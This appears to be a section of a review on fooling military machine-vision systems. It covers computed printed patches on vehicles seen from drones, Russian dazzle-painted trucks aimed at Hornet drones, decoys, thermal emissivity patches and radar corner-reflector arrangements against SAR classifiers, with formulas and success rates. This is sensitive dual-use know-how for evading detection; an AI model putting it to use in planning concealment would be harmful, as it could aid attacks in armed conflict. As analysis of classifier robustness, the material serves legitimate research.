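In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one detector, FCOS, missed 5.3% of vehicles carrying a computed decal and 4.9% of those carrying an ordinary design of the same size. Across the four detectors tested, the ordinary design accounted for between a third and nine-tenths of the computed decal's apparent effect. The computed pattern made a much larger difference against some models that label every pixel. DeepLabv3, the most vulnerable of these, missed 77% of vehicles with the computed decal and 17% with the ordinary design.

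Adding an object to a vehicle can improve a model's recognition of it. The researchers' simulated vehicles included a box truck with a large, featureless body, which one model recognised only in part. A plain grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of images. An adversarial patch on that truck has to offset this improvement before it can make the outline worse than it was with no patch.

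### What the printer and the camera remove

When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned their colour chart, the colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. The colours in a patch computed from an ordinary digital palette typically differed by 8 units from the nearest colour their printer could make, on a scale where 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice. That difference was zero for a patch computed from the measured colours.

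The camera removes fine detail. A texel is one pixel of the pattern itself, as opposed to one pixel of the photograph. The number of texels that fall across a single image pixel is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of texels along one side of the patch, $s$ is the length of that side in metres, and $g$ is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, also in metres. Shrestha and colleagues used a 2-metre patch with 256 texels per side and images with 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel:

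$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2$$

The patch is only about 36 pixels across in the photograph, so each image pixel averages a block of about seven by seven texels into one colour. Fine red and green stripes would reach the detector as a single muddy shade, and features much narrower than 6 centimetres vanish.

A more detailed pattern file would not help, because with a larger $R$ the camera just averages more texels together. The attacker has to use coarser shapes or a bigger patch. The limit depends on $g$, the ground covered by each pixel, and not on distance alone. Doubling the distance doubles $g$ with a given lens, but a longer lens can bring it back down.

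This limit probably also explains why, in Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips computed without the smoothness penalty lowered the objectness score by only 33%, compared with 79% at the penalty weight they chose. Their software shrank each picture to 256 pixels across before running the detector, which would have removed much of the speckle. At sixteen times the chosen weight, the strips became nearly uniform in colour and the reduction was also smaller, at 47%.

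In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the printable patch quickly lost its effect as the camera rose. The figures below are for SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel, with the camera pointing almost straight down.

| Simulated height | Vehicles the model lost |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 metres | 69% |
| 30 to 40 metres | 18% |
| 40 to 50 metres | 7% |
| 50 to 63 metres | 4% |

The pattern also became less effective as the camera moved away from vertical. Across all heights, the model lost 29% of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, 4% at 40 to 50 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. The control design had almost no effect at any height or angle, so the decline in losses came from the pattern becoming less effective. Time of day made less difference, with losses between 11% and 17%.

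### Twenty-one failures on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues then printed their decal at a small scale, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. A model photographed from proportionally closer looks the same size as a real vehicle, so a photograph taken at short range can simulate one taken from the air. They took 24 pairs of photographs, 21 of which corresponded to heights within the simulated range. In those 21 pairs, the detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the decal.

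This looks like a clear failure, but the sample is too small to show one. If the decal really succeeds with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate still compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The simulated success rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, just inside this bound. A decal that worked as well as in simulation would still have about a 7% chance of failing 21 times in a row. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the decal stopped working when printed or still worked as rarely as it did in simulation.

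The upper bound is also too low, because the 21 pairs came from seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position resemble each other. Counting each position as one independent trial raises the bound to about 35%.

The decal succeeded once, in one of the three pairs outside the simulated range. The camera was at its closest, equivalent to a height of less than 19 metres, and the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. One success is weak evidence, but it fits the simulated pattern of stronger effects at low heights. The researchers photographed toys indoors and on a driveway, and they make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

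### A Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports sceptical findings from a trial on a real vehicle. The team, most of whom worked at RAND, hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert and collected 22 videos, mostly from about 120 metres up. They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One had only general training, and the team had tuned the other three on satellite images, images from aircraft and images from a low-flying drone, respectively.

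Unlike Du's patches, theirs were designed to increase the detector's total error. This tended to produce many false detections inside the patch and suppress detections of real objects elsewhere in the picture. In digital tests against the version tuned on drone images, the larger patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71.

The team then printed patches up to 1.2 metres square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detector still drew a box around the Jeep, often labelled "truck", and made no false detections on the patches.

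The researchers made several checks to rule out a simple mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections, so the prints themselves could produce the effect. A photograph of a white wall produced none. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the desert scenery was not the cause. But the effect disappeared in phone photographs of the Jeep with the patches attached.

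The most likely cause is the change in size. In the satellite images used for one of the patches, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres across on the ground. The team printed it at 1.2 metres, a fortyfold reduction. In a digital test, shrinking that patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect completely. The team had computed only one of its patches to tolerate changes in size, and doing so did not improve the results.

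In RAND's feasibility study, Zhang and colleagues give a slightly milder account of what appears to be the same trial. They report that below about 30 metres the patches sometimes made the detector draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, and that above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The accounts are compatible, since the patches did affect the detector, but not in the way they were designed to or in a way that would help hide the Jeep.

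### An attack that distance does not weaken

A digital experiment at TNO seems to contradict all this. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf attacked a YOLOv3 detector with an overlay covering the entire video frame. The overlay changed no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, so it is hard for a person to notice. The videos showed nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at ranges from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Each drove in a circle, so the camera saw it from every side and in changing positions.

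The researchers computed one overlay using only vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at the other ranges. Mean average precision fell by a median of more than 95%. They got a similar result when they computed an overlay on two vehicles and applied it to the other seven.

An attacker cannot paint such an overlay on a tank and would have to break into the camera or its video stream, which van Lier and colleagues consider unlikely to succeed against a well-protected military system. Software adds the overlay after the lens has formed the picture, so it keeps its full size and sharpness however far away the vehicle is. A printed patch looks smaller in the image as the vehicle gets further away. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier TNO work on patches by den Hollander and colleagues, which found a weaker effect at greater distances. The overlay result therefore shows that a detector can be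 vulnerable at every range, but it does not show that a printed pattern can exploit this.

### Why the trials disagree

The printed trials differed in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep | Two die-cast models |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, four versions | RetinaNet |
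| Height | 40 and 60 metres | Mostly about 120 metres | Equivalent of 21 to 49 metres |
| Images used to compute the pattern | The same two scenes | Existing image collections | A simulated city |
| Purpose of the pattern | Lower the car's score | Increase the detector's total error | Weaken the evidence for a vehicle |

Du and colleagues computed each patch on hundreds of images of the street or car park where they would test it, taken from the same height. An experiment by Shrestha and colleagues suggests how much such specific preparation helps. When they computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 simulated images, every patch hid its vehicle from the model. A single patch that had to work for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded in 42% of the same images. Du's patches fall between these two cases, since they had to cope with different cars and light but not with a new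 place or height.

By contrast, the desert patches' designers knew the detectors' weights but computed the patterns on other people's images, mostly without varying the size, and then tested them at two to three times Du's height. The patches failed, which is good evidence that patches don't survive large changes of scale unless designed to, but weaker evidence against a patch designed for the right scale from the start. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even a much better-funded attempt would struggle in a wide range of conditions, but they call this a conjecture and say they did not explore the possibilities systematically.

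So the results can all be right. A printed patch can work when the attacker knows the detector, the place and the approximate height of the camera, and when enough of the pattern's detail reaches the lens. Each unmet condition makes failure more likely. None of the three teams ran a direct test, which would use one detector, one computed patch and one ordinary sheet of the same size, and film several vehicles at a series of distances from 20 to 120 metres.

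### Whether an army would bother

Zhang and colleagues argue that practical obstacles make patterns designed to hide objects less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a good deal about the model and cannot choose the angle or distance from which the other side looks. A surveillance aircraft may be 250 kilometres away, and Zhang's team estimates that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field. The larger patches in the desert trial imply a similar size, since 320 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel comes to 96 metres. Something that big might cover a building or a parked missile launcher, but it can't travel on a truck.

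They also argue that video favours the defender. Even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. This calculation assumes that each frame is independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so detections would probably come in bursts, and the longer gaps between bursts would make the vehicle harder to track.

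The size argument is strongest for the long-range surveillance that RAND had in mind. It is weaker for a small attack drone, whose camera captures more of a pattern's detail as it nears its target. Du's side-street results suggest that a patch the size of a car roof can matter at 40 metres. However, both full-size trials used footage from above, while an approaching drone usually views a vehicle from the side or at a slant.

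RAND also objects that an army usually has cheaper and more effective ways to hide something, none of which require knowledge of the opponent's model. Hartnett and colleagues make the same point about road signs, where an attacker could print a computed sticker to confuse a self-driving car or just throw a sheet over the sign. They argue that a computed patch is worth the trouble only if it works better than such alternatives, including printed pictures of other objects. They did not test any of these alternatives against their patches, so the comparison is still a matter of judgement for vehicles seen from the air.

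## Striped paint, decoys and other disguises made without computation

An army can disguise a vehicle from a classifier without computing anything or seeing the model. It has to guess what the training images looked like, which is often easy because many of them show the army's own equipment. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of British and Ukrainian reporting, developers trained Ukraine's Hornet attack drones on thousands of hours of video of Russian military vehicles. Russian crews know what those vehicles look like, so they can make a real truck look different or build a decoy that looks the same.

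Making a truck look different takes it out of distribution, meaning it no longer resembles the training images. If a network recognises trucks partly by their dark green panels, white stripes across the panels remove some of the evidence it uses, and the confidence for "truck" may drop from 0.72 to below a threshold of 0.5, so that the network misses the truck. But training settles a network's outputs only for images like those in the training set, so the network might instead give the truck a confident wrong label, or still recognise it from its wheels and outline. Someone who paints the truck without access to the model can't check which of these happens, as they could if they were computing a pattern against it.

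The random control patterns in the experiments described earlier are a rough test of this approach, because they were not computed against a model. They often made detectors somewhat worse at finding vehicles, though usually much less so than computed patterns did. Unusual paint might work better against a military model than against one trained on civilian cars. Those cars come in many colours, so a detector trained on them probably relies little on colour, whereas a model trained on trucks that are nearly all dark green may depend on it.

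### The striped trucks of 2026

Photographs of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white markings began to circulate on Telegram at the end of May 2026. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, cites a 30 May report on a single KamAZ truck. Two days later, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described Ural and KamAZ heavy trucks in at least two patterns: roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. On some trucks the dark areas may just have been the original green.

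Russian military bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse drones, and one named the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine had been using since the spring. The polystyrene aircraft costs between $4,600 and $6,000, depending on the report, and can fly more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine was using it against supply trucks far behind the front, where Russian drivers had previously been fairly safe. Vesti.bg reports that such mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and May.

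Accounts differ on how much the Hornet does by itself. A reference work by the defence publisher Janes lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement of targets. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative that speeds up military technology, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Both can be true, since the first describes what the drone can do and the second describes how Ukraine says it uses the drone. According to RFE/RL, the software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then flies into it without further help. This allows one operator to supervise several drones.

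Newdick suggests that the paint is meant for the search, not the drone's final dive. An operator with several drones in the air depends on software to know where to look, so a truck that the software never flags may go unexamined. Once the operator has selected the truck, the stripes are probably useless and may even help the drone, because tracking software often follows an object by its high-contrast edges.

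Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint could be more effective than many people realise, because it makes the trucks look unlike the images the classifier was trained on. De Cubber, the Belgian specialist, said that patterns missing from the drone's data would certainly affect its detector. Both based their views on how classifiers generally work, and neither reported testing the Hornet's software.

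One of the Russian bloggers who published the photographs doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 report. In the same report, Branka Marijan, who studies military technology at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said paint would offer little protection if the drone mainly used a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London said the result would also depend on how the drone combined its cameras and whether the paint reduced the truck's heat signature.

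Ukrainian analysts quoted in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* objected that naval dazzle paint was made to mislead optical rangefinders about large, distant ships, while machine vision works on different principles. This is a good reason not to treat the naval history as evidence that stripes work on trucks, but it doesn't refute Humphreys, whose argument depends on what the training data contains and would apply equally to pink spots.

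Since then, crews have tried other coverings. By July, some Russian drones also had high-contrast markings, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish reprint of an Economist article. A video showed a Russian van covered in mirrored panels. Kikar HaShabbat's *כדור דיסקו נייד* links the panels to the same threat but notes that observers expected them to attract human drone operators. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* reports that Russian troops began painting trucks orange instead of blue. Petro Andriushchenko, the Ukrainian official who reported the change, didn't know whether the troops wanted to confuse the drones or had run out of blue paint.

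These experiments suit an army that doesn't have its opponent's model. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces have captured and dismantled a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work. They can still try stripes, mirrors and orange paint without that software.

No published measurement shows whether any of this works. Testing it would require comparing how often the drones' software flags striped and plain trucks on the same roads, in similar light and at similar distances. Ukraine could collect those figures but has good reason to keep them secret. Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but mostly before the stripes became known. A defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia over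 three months, most of them with AI guidance. The campaign evidently continued on a large scale, but the total doesn't show how striped trucks fared. Brave1's spokesperson told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, but outsiders can't check that claim.

### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine's developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. The swirling designs may have been the first such change, but they appeared so soon after the stripes that different units could have come up with the two patterns independently.

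Each new pattern works best while it is rare. If only one truck in a hundred has stripes, the developers have few pictures to train the model on, but if every truck has them, each reconnaissance flight brings back more examples and the model soon learns that stripes are a normal feature of trucks. A commander who orders successful paint for the whole fleet therefore shortens the time it stays effective.

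The expense and effort of each round are hard to judge. Paint is cheap, but repainting takes trucks off the road and must be repeated for every new design. Retraining the software requires images of the disguised trucks, which are harder to collect when the disguise works because the software doesn't flag them. People have to find those trucks in the video and label them by hand.

Developers can avoid some of this work with artificial images. Newdick notes that they can train models quickly in simulation, and an image generator like TNO's could supply extra pictures of a new paint scheme. A developer could also put thousands of random patterns on a 3D model of a truck and train on all of them, so that the network learns to rely less on surface pattern and more on shape. One round of this training could prepare the network for many future paint schemes, though it remains unclear how well it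 would work against an unlimited variety of patterns. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, warned that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern arrived.

Retraining a model to recognise the Russian paint could also put civilians at risk. Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag things that merely resemble it, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building. Developers can reduce the risk by adding pictures of striped civilian objects labelled as harmless, but only for the kinds of objects they anticipate.

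### Easier for people to see

A striped truck is easier for a person to spot against trees than a dark green one. Newdick therefore thinks the striped paint is useful only where Ukrainian observers are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a drone's camera. The paint's value depends on how much of the searching is done by people and how much by software.

Suppose that software flags 80% of plain trucks and 50% of striped ones, and that an operator watching the video independently notices 30% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones. These numbers are invented. If the operator looks only at what the software flags, the paint cuts the share of trucks brought to the operator's attention from 80% to 50%. If the operator also watches the whole video, the chance that at least one of them finds the truck is

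$$1 - (1-0.8)(1-0.3) = 0.86$$

for a plain truck and

$$1 - (1-0.5)(1-0.6) = 0.80$$

for a striped one. The benefit has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 6. Slightly worse results against the software, or slightly sharper-eyed operators, would turn it into a loss.

The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express observed that an operator using a thermal camera may not notice the stripes. If so, the stripes don't add to the risk of being spotted by a person, but they also won't fool software that uses the same thermal picture.

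The stripes can also become a target. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar and any vehicle that has them is presumably hostile. A plain truck on a road shared with civilian traffic leaves some doubt about whose it is, so once the drones are retrained, a striped truck could be in more danger than a plain one.

### Dazzle paint at sea

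The popular name for the trucks' paint, dazzle, comes from the First World War. Norman Wilkinson, a British artist, devised dazzle paint in 1917 to reduce losses to German submarines. A submarine commander had to aim a torpedo ahead of a moving ship, so he needed to estimate the ship's speed and heading through a periscope. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that commanders judged these from cues such as the height of the masts and the angle of the bow. Clashing geometric shapes made the cues harder to read.

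A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in a minute. If the commander misjudged its heading by 20 degrees, after a minute the ship would be about 130 metres from where he expected it, which could be enough for a miss.

Navies painted thousands of ships this way, but the Admiralty's mixed figures from 1918 did not settle whether the paint protected them. Even a clear success would be weak evidence about trucks. Wilkinson wanted a person who had already seen and recognised the ship to misjudge its heading. The Russian crews presumably want software to miss the truck or fail to recognise it as one. A pattern could do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

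### Tyres on wings and Marines in a box

Russia had tried a similar trick on aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed bombers and strike aircraft parked with old tyres on their wings. In one picture from Engels-2 air base, a Tu-95MS bomber also had tyres along the top of its fuselage. From above, a bomber has a simple outline with long, clean edges, and the tyres break up the plain surfaces inside it with rows of dark circles. Ground crews can rearrange the tyres in minutes and remove them before a flight, which they can't do with paint.

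In September 2024, Moore gave tyres on wings as a classic example of how a small change can stop many computer vision models from recognising an aircraft. Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of what the Russians intended. But she was discussing AI models and their data, and the quoted remark includes no failure rate and no case of a missile missing a bomber. The weapons involved may not have used a classifier. Some cruise missiles compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target, and tyres could spoil that match even if the missile used no learned features.

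The best-known test with people rests on the account of one man, Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Root told Paul Scharre about it, Scharre included it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats it from the book. Root had first-hand knowledge, since DARPA (2019) names him as the manager of Squad X, the programme that developed the detector.

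Root told Scharre that a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to get to the robot carrying the sensor and touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree.

The Marines did not have the network's weights, but they knew exactly what was in its training data because they had been in it. The detector had been trained for six days to recognize them walking, so they avoided looking like people walking. Few opponents know that much about a detector's training. Task & Purpose does not report how often the detector found Marines who approached normally that day, so it is unclear whether it was a good detector with a blind spot or a poor one. Scharre cautioned that the test did not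 represent what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. The somersaults still show that a disguise can consist entirely of movement.

### Decoys

A decoy copies the features that a model has learned to associate with a target, and it needs only those the sensor can detect. Russia has painted the outlines of submarines and aircraft on the ground at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A flat shape can pass for a solid one when the camera is directly overhead, but it is much less convincing from the side, or in low sun when a real aircraft would cast a long shadow. To fool a thermal camera or radar, a decoy must also imitate the target's heat or radar echoes.

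*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes two aims of military deception, making the enemy less certain and making the enemy more certain of something false. Stripes and tyres serve the first aim, and a good decoy serves the second. Where people check the software's results, a decoy is usually harder to make work because it has to convince them as well, while a striped truck can succeed without looking like anything in particular.

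In autumn 2026, Russian troops were setting up dummy firing positions beside roads in occupied Ukraine, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. Photographs showed pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, imitating the mobile teams that shoot at drones. A Ukrainian monitoring channel also reported mannequins in small roadside shelters. UNN says the dummies are probably meant to fool Hornet drones with machine vision, but adds that there is no reliable data on whether they work.

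The number of weapons that decoys waste depends on how many there are and how convincing they look. Suppose a road has $N$ real trucks and $D$ dummies, and that the attacker strikes each real truck with probability $r$ and each dummy with probability $f$. The share of strikes wasted on dummies is

$$W = \frac{Df}{Df + Nr}$$

With 100 trucks, 50 dummies, $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.6$, the attacker strikes 80 trucks and 30 dummies, wasting 27% of the drones it uses. At $6,000 per drone, each strike on a real truck costs $8,250 instead of $6,000. The attacker can probably afford that, and a dummy that includes a real pickup may cost more than the drone that destroys it. Decoys help their owner far more against a cruise missile, or when the attacker has few weapons left. They can also occupy a drone while a convoy passes.

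A decoy can do further damage after the strike if the attacker uses the drone's video as training data. Someone who believes the drone hit a machine-gun team will label the dummy as one. Software that saves its own detections as training examples will make the same mistake without a person checking the label. The retrained model then treats the dummy's features, such as stiff figures that never move, as signs of a real target, which makes the drone more likely to attack the next dummy. This resembles data poisoning, except that the opponent never touches the developer's computers. The risk is inferred from how training works, not from a documented case in Ukraine. Developers can limit the damage by training only on strikes that another source has confirmed, though this leaves them with a smaller training set.

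### Chinese drills with real and false targets

The Chinese military trains in this kind of deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a large training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue side appeared to destroy the Red side's artillery. Many of Blue's targets were decoy guns and imitations of the signatures real units give off. Blue's guns revealed their positions by firing at them, and Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units by the time the umpires stopped the exercise.

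Here, the exposure of Blue's guns mattered more than the wasted shells. A decoy that draws a single cheap round can be very valuable if it reveals where the round came from. The report gives no count of the decoys Blue fired at and does not separate errors by Blue's AI-assisted targeting from errors by its officers, so the exercise is better evidence of what the Chinese military practises than of how easily its decoys fool a classifier.

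Drone crews also practise spotting decoys. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added what it called "real and fake targets" to its drills for pilots to tell apart. A Chinese study from 2024 proposes a way for underwater drones to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship.

These drills are part of what Chinese military writers call counter-AI warfare. An article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, divides it into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends carrying out all three at once. Attacks on data include false or corrupted examples, as well as coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms include moving in unexpected ways, as the somersaulting Marines did. Attacks on computing power include striking data centres and flooding sensors with more noise than the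 enemy's computers can process. Chinese companies already sell some of the equipment, including a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts.

The same newspaper has warned Chinese commanders about their own dependence on AI. It recommends adding deception to simulations and war games, so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice from a model.

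## Deceiving thermal cameras, radar and combined sensors

Black-and-white stripes change how a truck looks in daylight, but they barely affect the heat it gives off or the radar echoes it returns. A thermal camera or radar might therefore detect a truck that an ordinary camera misses. This depends on how easily an opponent can deceive each sensor separately and on how the software combines their data.

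### Heat and emissivity

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, and produces a single-channel picture instead of a colour one. A classifier trained on such pictures learns the outlines and warm spots of its targets, such as a person's silhouette or a truck's engine, exhaust and tyres. An opponent can change either the temperature of a surface or its material. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, start from the standard formula for the power a surface radiates per square metre:

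$$j = \epsilon \sigma T^4$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The emissivity $\epsilon$, a material property between 0 and 1, is the surface's radiation divided by the maximum possible at that temperature. Industrial ceramics have an emissivity of about 0.90, and polished aluminium about 0.15, even under a suitable dark coating. Most ordinary paints have a high emissivity whatever their colour, so black and white stripes at the same temperature look almost alike to a thermal camera. In strong sun the black stripes can get warmer than the white ones, which may make the pattern visible.

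Huang and colleagues prefer patterns made of different materials to patterns made by heating, because wind and sunlight disturb temperatures. They argue that a material pattern keeps its relative contrast when the weather changes. This is too optimistic, because a surface that emits poorly also reflects well, so the aluminium sends the camera heat from its surroundings. For two opaque materials at the same temperature $T$, in surroundings at temperature $T_s$, the difference in radiation is

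$$\Delta j = (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)\,\sigma\,(T^4 - T_s^4)$$

On a hull at 40°C in surroundings at 15°C, the radiation leaving the ceramic and the aluminium differs by about 116 watts per square metre, compared with 409 if reflection is ignored. On a truck that has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings, the pattern disappears. Huang and colleagues ignore reflection because they assume the object is warmer than its surroundings, which fits a running engine better than a truck parked overnight.

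Insulation lowers a vehicle's outside temperature, but heat from a running engine must still escape, often through the exhaust. An unheated decoy, by contrast, settles at air temperature, so the roadside mannequins described earlier would need a heat source to resemble living soldiers in a thermal image. A dummy truck would need several heat sources, in the right places and at plausible temperatures, because a uniformly warm box does not look like a truck with a hot engine and cooler sides.

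Some infrared methods do not work on thermal cameras. In *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield*, an inquiry for a US defence information centre, Piner and Motes (2021) list near-infrared light among the options against target recognition. This light can dazzle many night-vision cameras, but its wavelengths are too short for thermal cameras to detect.

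### A switchable thermal pattern

Researchers can compute thermal patterns much as they compute printed ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdvDyn* for patches worn on the chest. Most of the team work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. Their pattern is a grid of eight by six blocks. Each block either has low emissivity, which makes it look cold, or is left at ordinary body warmth. The team used software to choose which blocks would look cold, so that the detector's internal features for the person resembled those for the background.

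In edited thermal images, the pattern hid 81% of people from YOLOv5, compared with 5% for a random pattern. A plain dark square of the same size also hid far fewer people than the pattern did. The pattern was less effective against some other detectors, hiding 50% of people from DETR and 24% from YOLOv8.

Chen and colleagues then made the patches from foil and tape and filmed people wearing them. Indoors, at distances of 2 to 8 metres, the patches worked 94% of the time, while the detector found 98.7% of people without one. Outdoors, the results depended heavily on the background, so the team computed separate patterns for fields and cities. They also built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with an electrical signal, so the wearer can switch patterns.

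| Pattern | Foil, field | Foil, city | Switchable panel, field | Switchable panel, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82% | 53% | not reported | not reported |
| Computed for fields | 91% | 31% | 82% | 42% |
| Computed for cities | 69% | 80% | 69% | 56% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for switching, but the highest outdoor figure in the results, 91.18%, came from a fixed foil pattern. Even with the right pattern selected, the switchable panel did only about as well as the general foil patch, which never changes. The panel's coarser grid probably explains part of this, since a six-by-four grid also did worse than an eight-by-six one in the digital tests. Wearing the wrong pattern lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points with the panel and up to 49 with foil, so a fixed pattern is risky for someone who moves between fields and streets.

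The outdoor results include no plain patch as a control, and the distances are short. Chen and colleagues report a similar ranking of patterns beyond 15 metres, but a drone usually searches from much further away, where a chest-sized grid would blur into a few pixels on a thermal camera.

### Bright points in a radar image

Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses along its flight path and builds an image from their echoes. Smooth, slanted surfaces reflect the pulses away and look dark, while edges and corners that reflect them back appear as bright points. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where its body blocks the beam. The MSTAR experiments described earlier show that a classifier learns how these points are arranged, and often learns the surrounding ground too.

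An opponent can add bright points to a radar image with corner reflectors, which are made of three metal plates at right angles. A radar pulse that enters the corner bounces off the plates and returns the way it came. The strength of the echo grows with the fourth power of the plates' side length, so doubling the length makes the echo sixteen times as strong. A fairly small reflector can therefore be as bright as part of a tank.

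This makes reflectors useful in decoys, since a plain fabric inflatable tank returns only a weak echo. A single reflector may deceive a radar that shows each vehicle as one blob, but it is much less convincing in a detailed image. In MSTAR, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres, so a seven-metre tank is about 23 pixels long and has many separate bright points. The decoy would have to imitate these points from every direction.

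A transmitter can also create a false echo by recording the radar's pulse and sending it back late. A delay of $\Delta t$ makes the echo appear further away by

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, so a delay of one microsecond adds 150 metres. To place a believable vehicle in a radar image, the transmitter must also reproduce the way a real echo changes as the aircraft flies past.

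### Reflectors placed to fool a classifier

The first attacks on radar classifiers changed the pixels of image files, which someone at the target cannot do. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) restricted the changes to those a physical model of radar echoes could generate, and introduced the term "adversarial scatterers" for them. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) simulated false objects placed near the target.

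A change that obeys the physics of echoes may still be impossible to make. For example, the 2022 method can place a scatterer in the vehicle's radar shadow. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that the beam would not reach a reflector there, so it would return nothing. The paper also objects that earlier methods assume the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will look and can aim the reflectors that way.

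Their own method looks for an arrangement of reflectors that works from all directions:

$$\max_{\Theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(I_n + R_n(\Theta)),\, l\big)$$

$I_n$ is a real MSTAR image of the vehicle from direction $n$, and $R_n(\Theta)$ is a simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction, given their positions and orientations $\Theta$. The classifier $f$ receives the sum of the two. The loss $L$ rises as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the true label $l$. The formula averages over viewing directions, as expectation over transformation does for printed patterns, but the search uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the best arrangements found so far.

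With four reflectors in computed positions, the classifier mislabelled 69.1% of the images it had previously labelled correctly. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. When four reflectors were placed at random, with one facing each quarter of the compass, the rate was only 7.4%, which is strong evidence that the arrangement matters and that adding bright spots is not enough. Arrangements computed against one classifier also worked on some others, though MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool.

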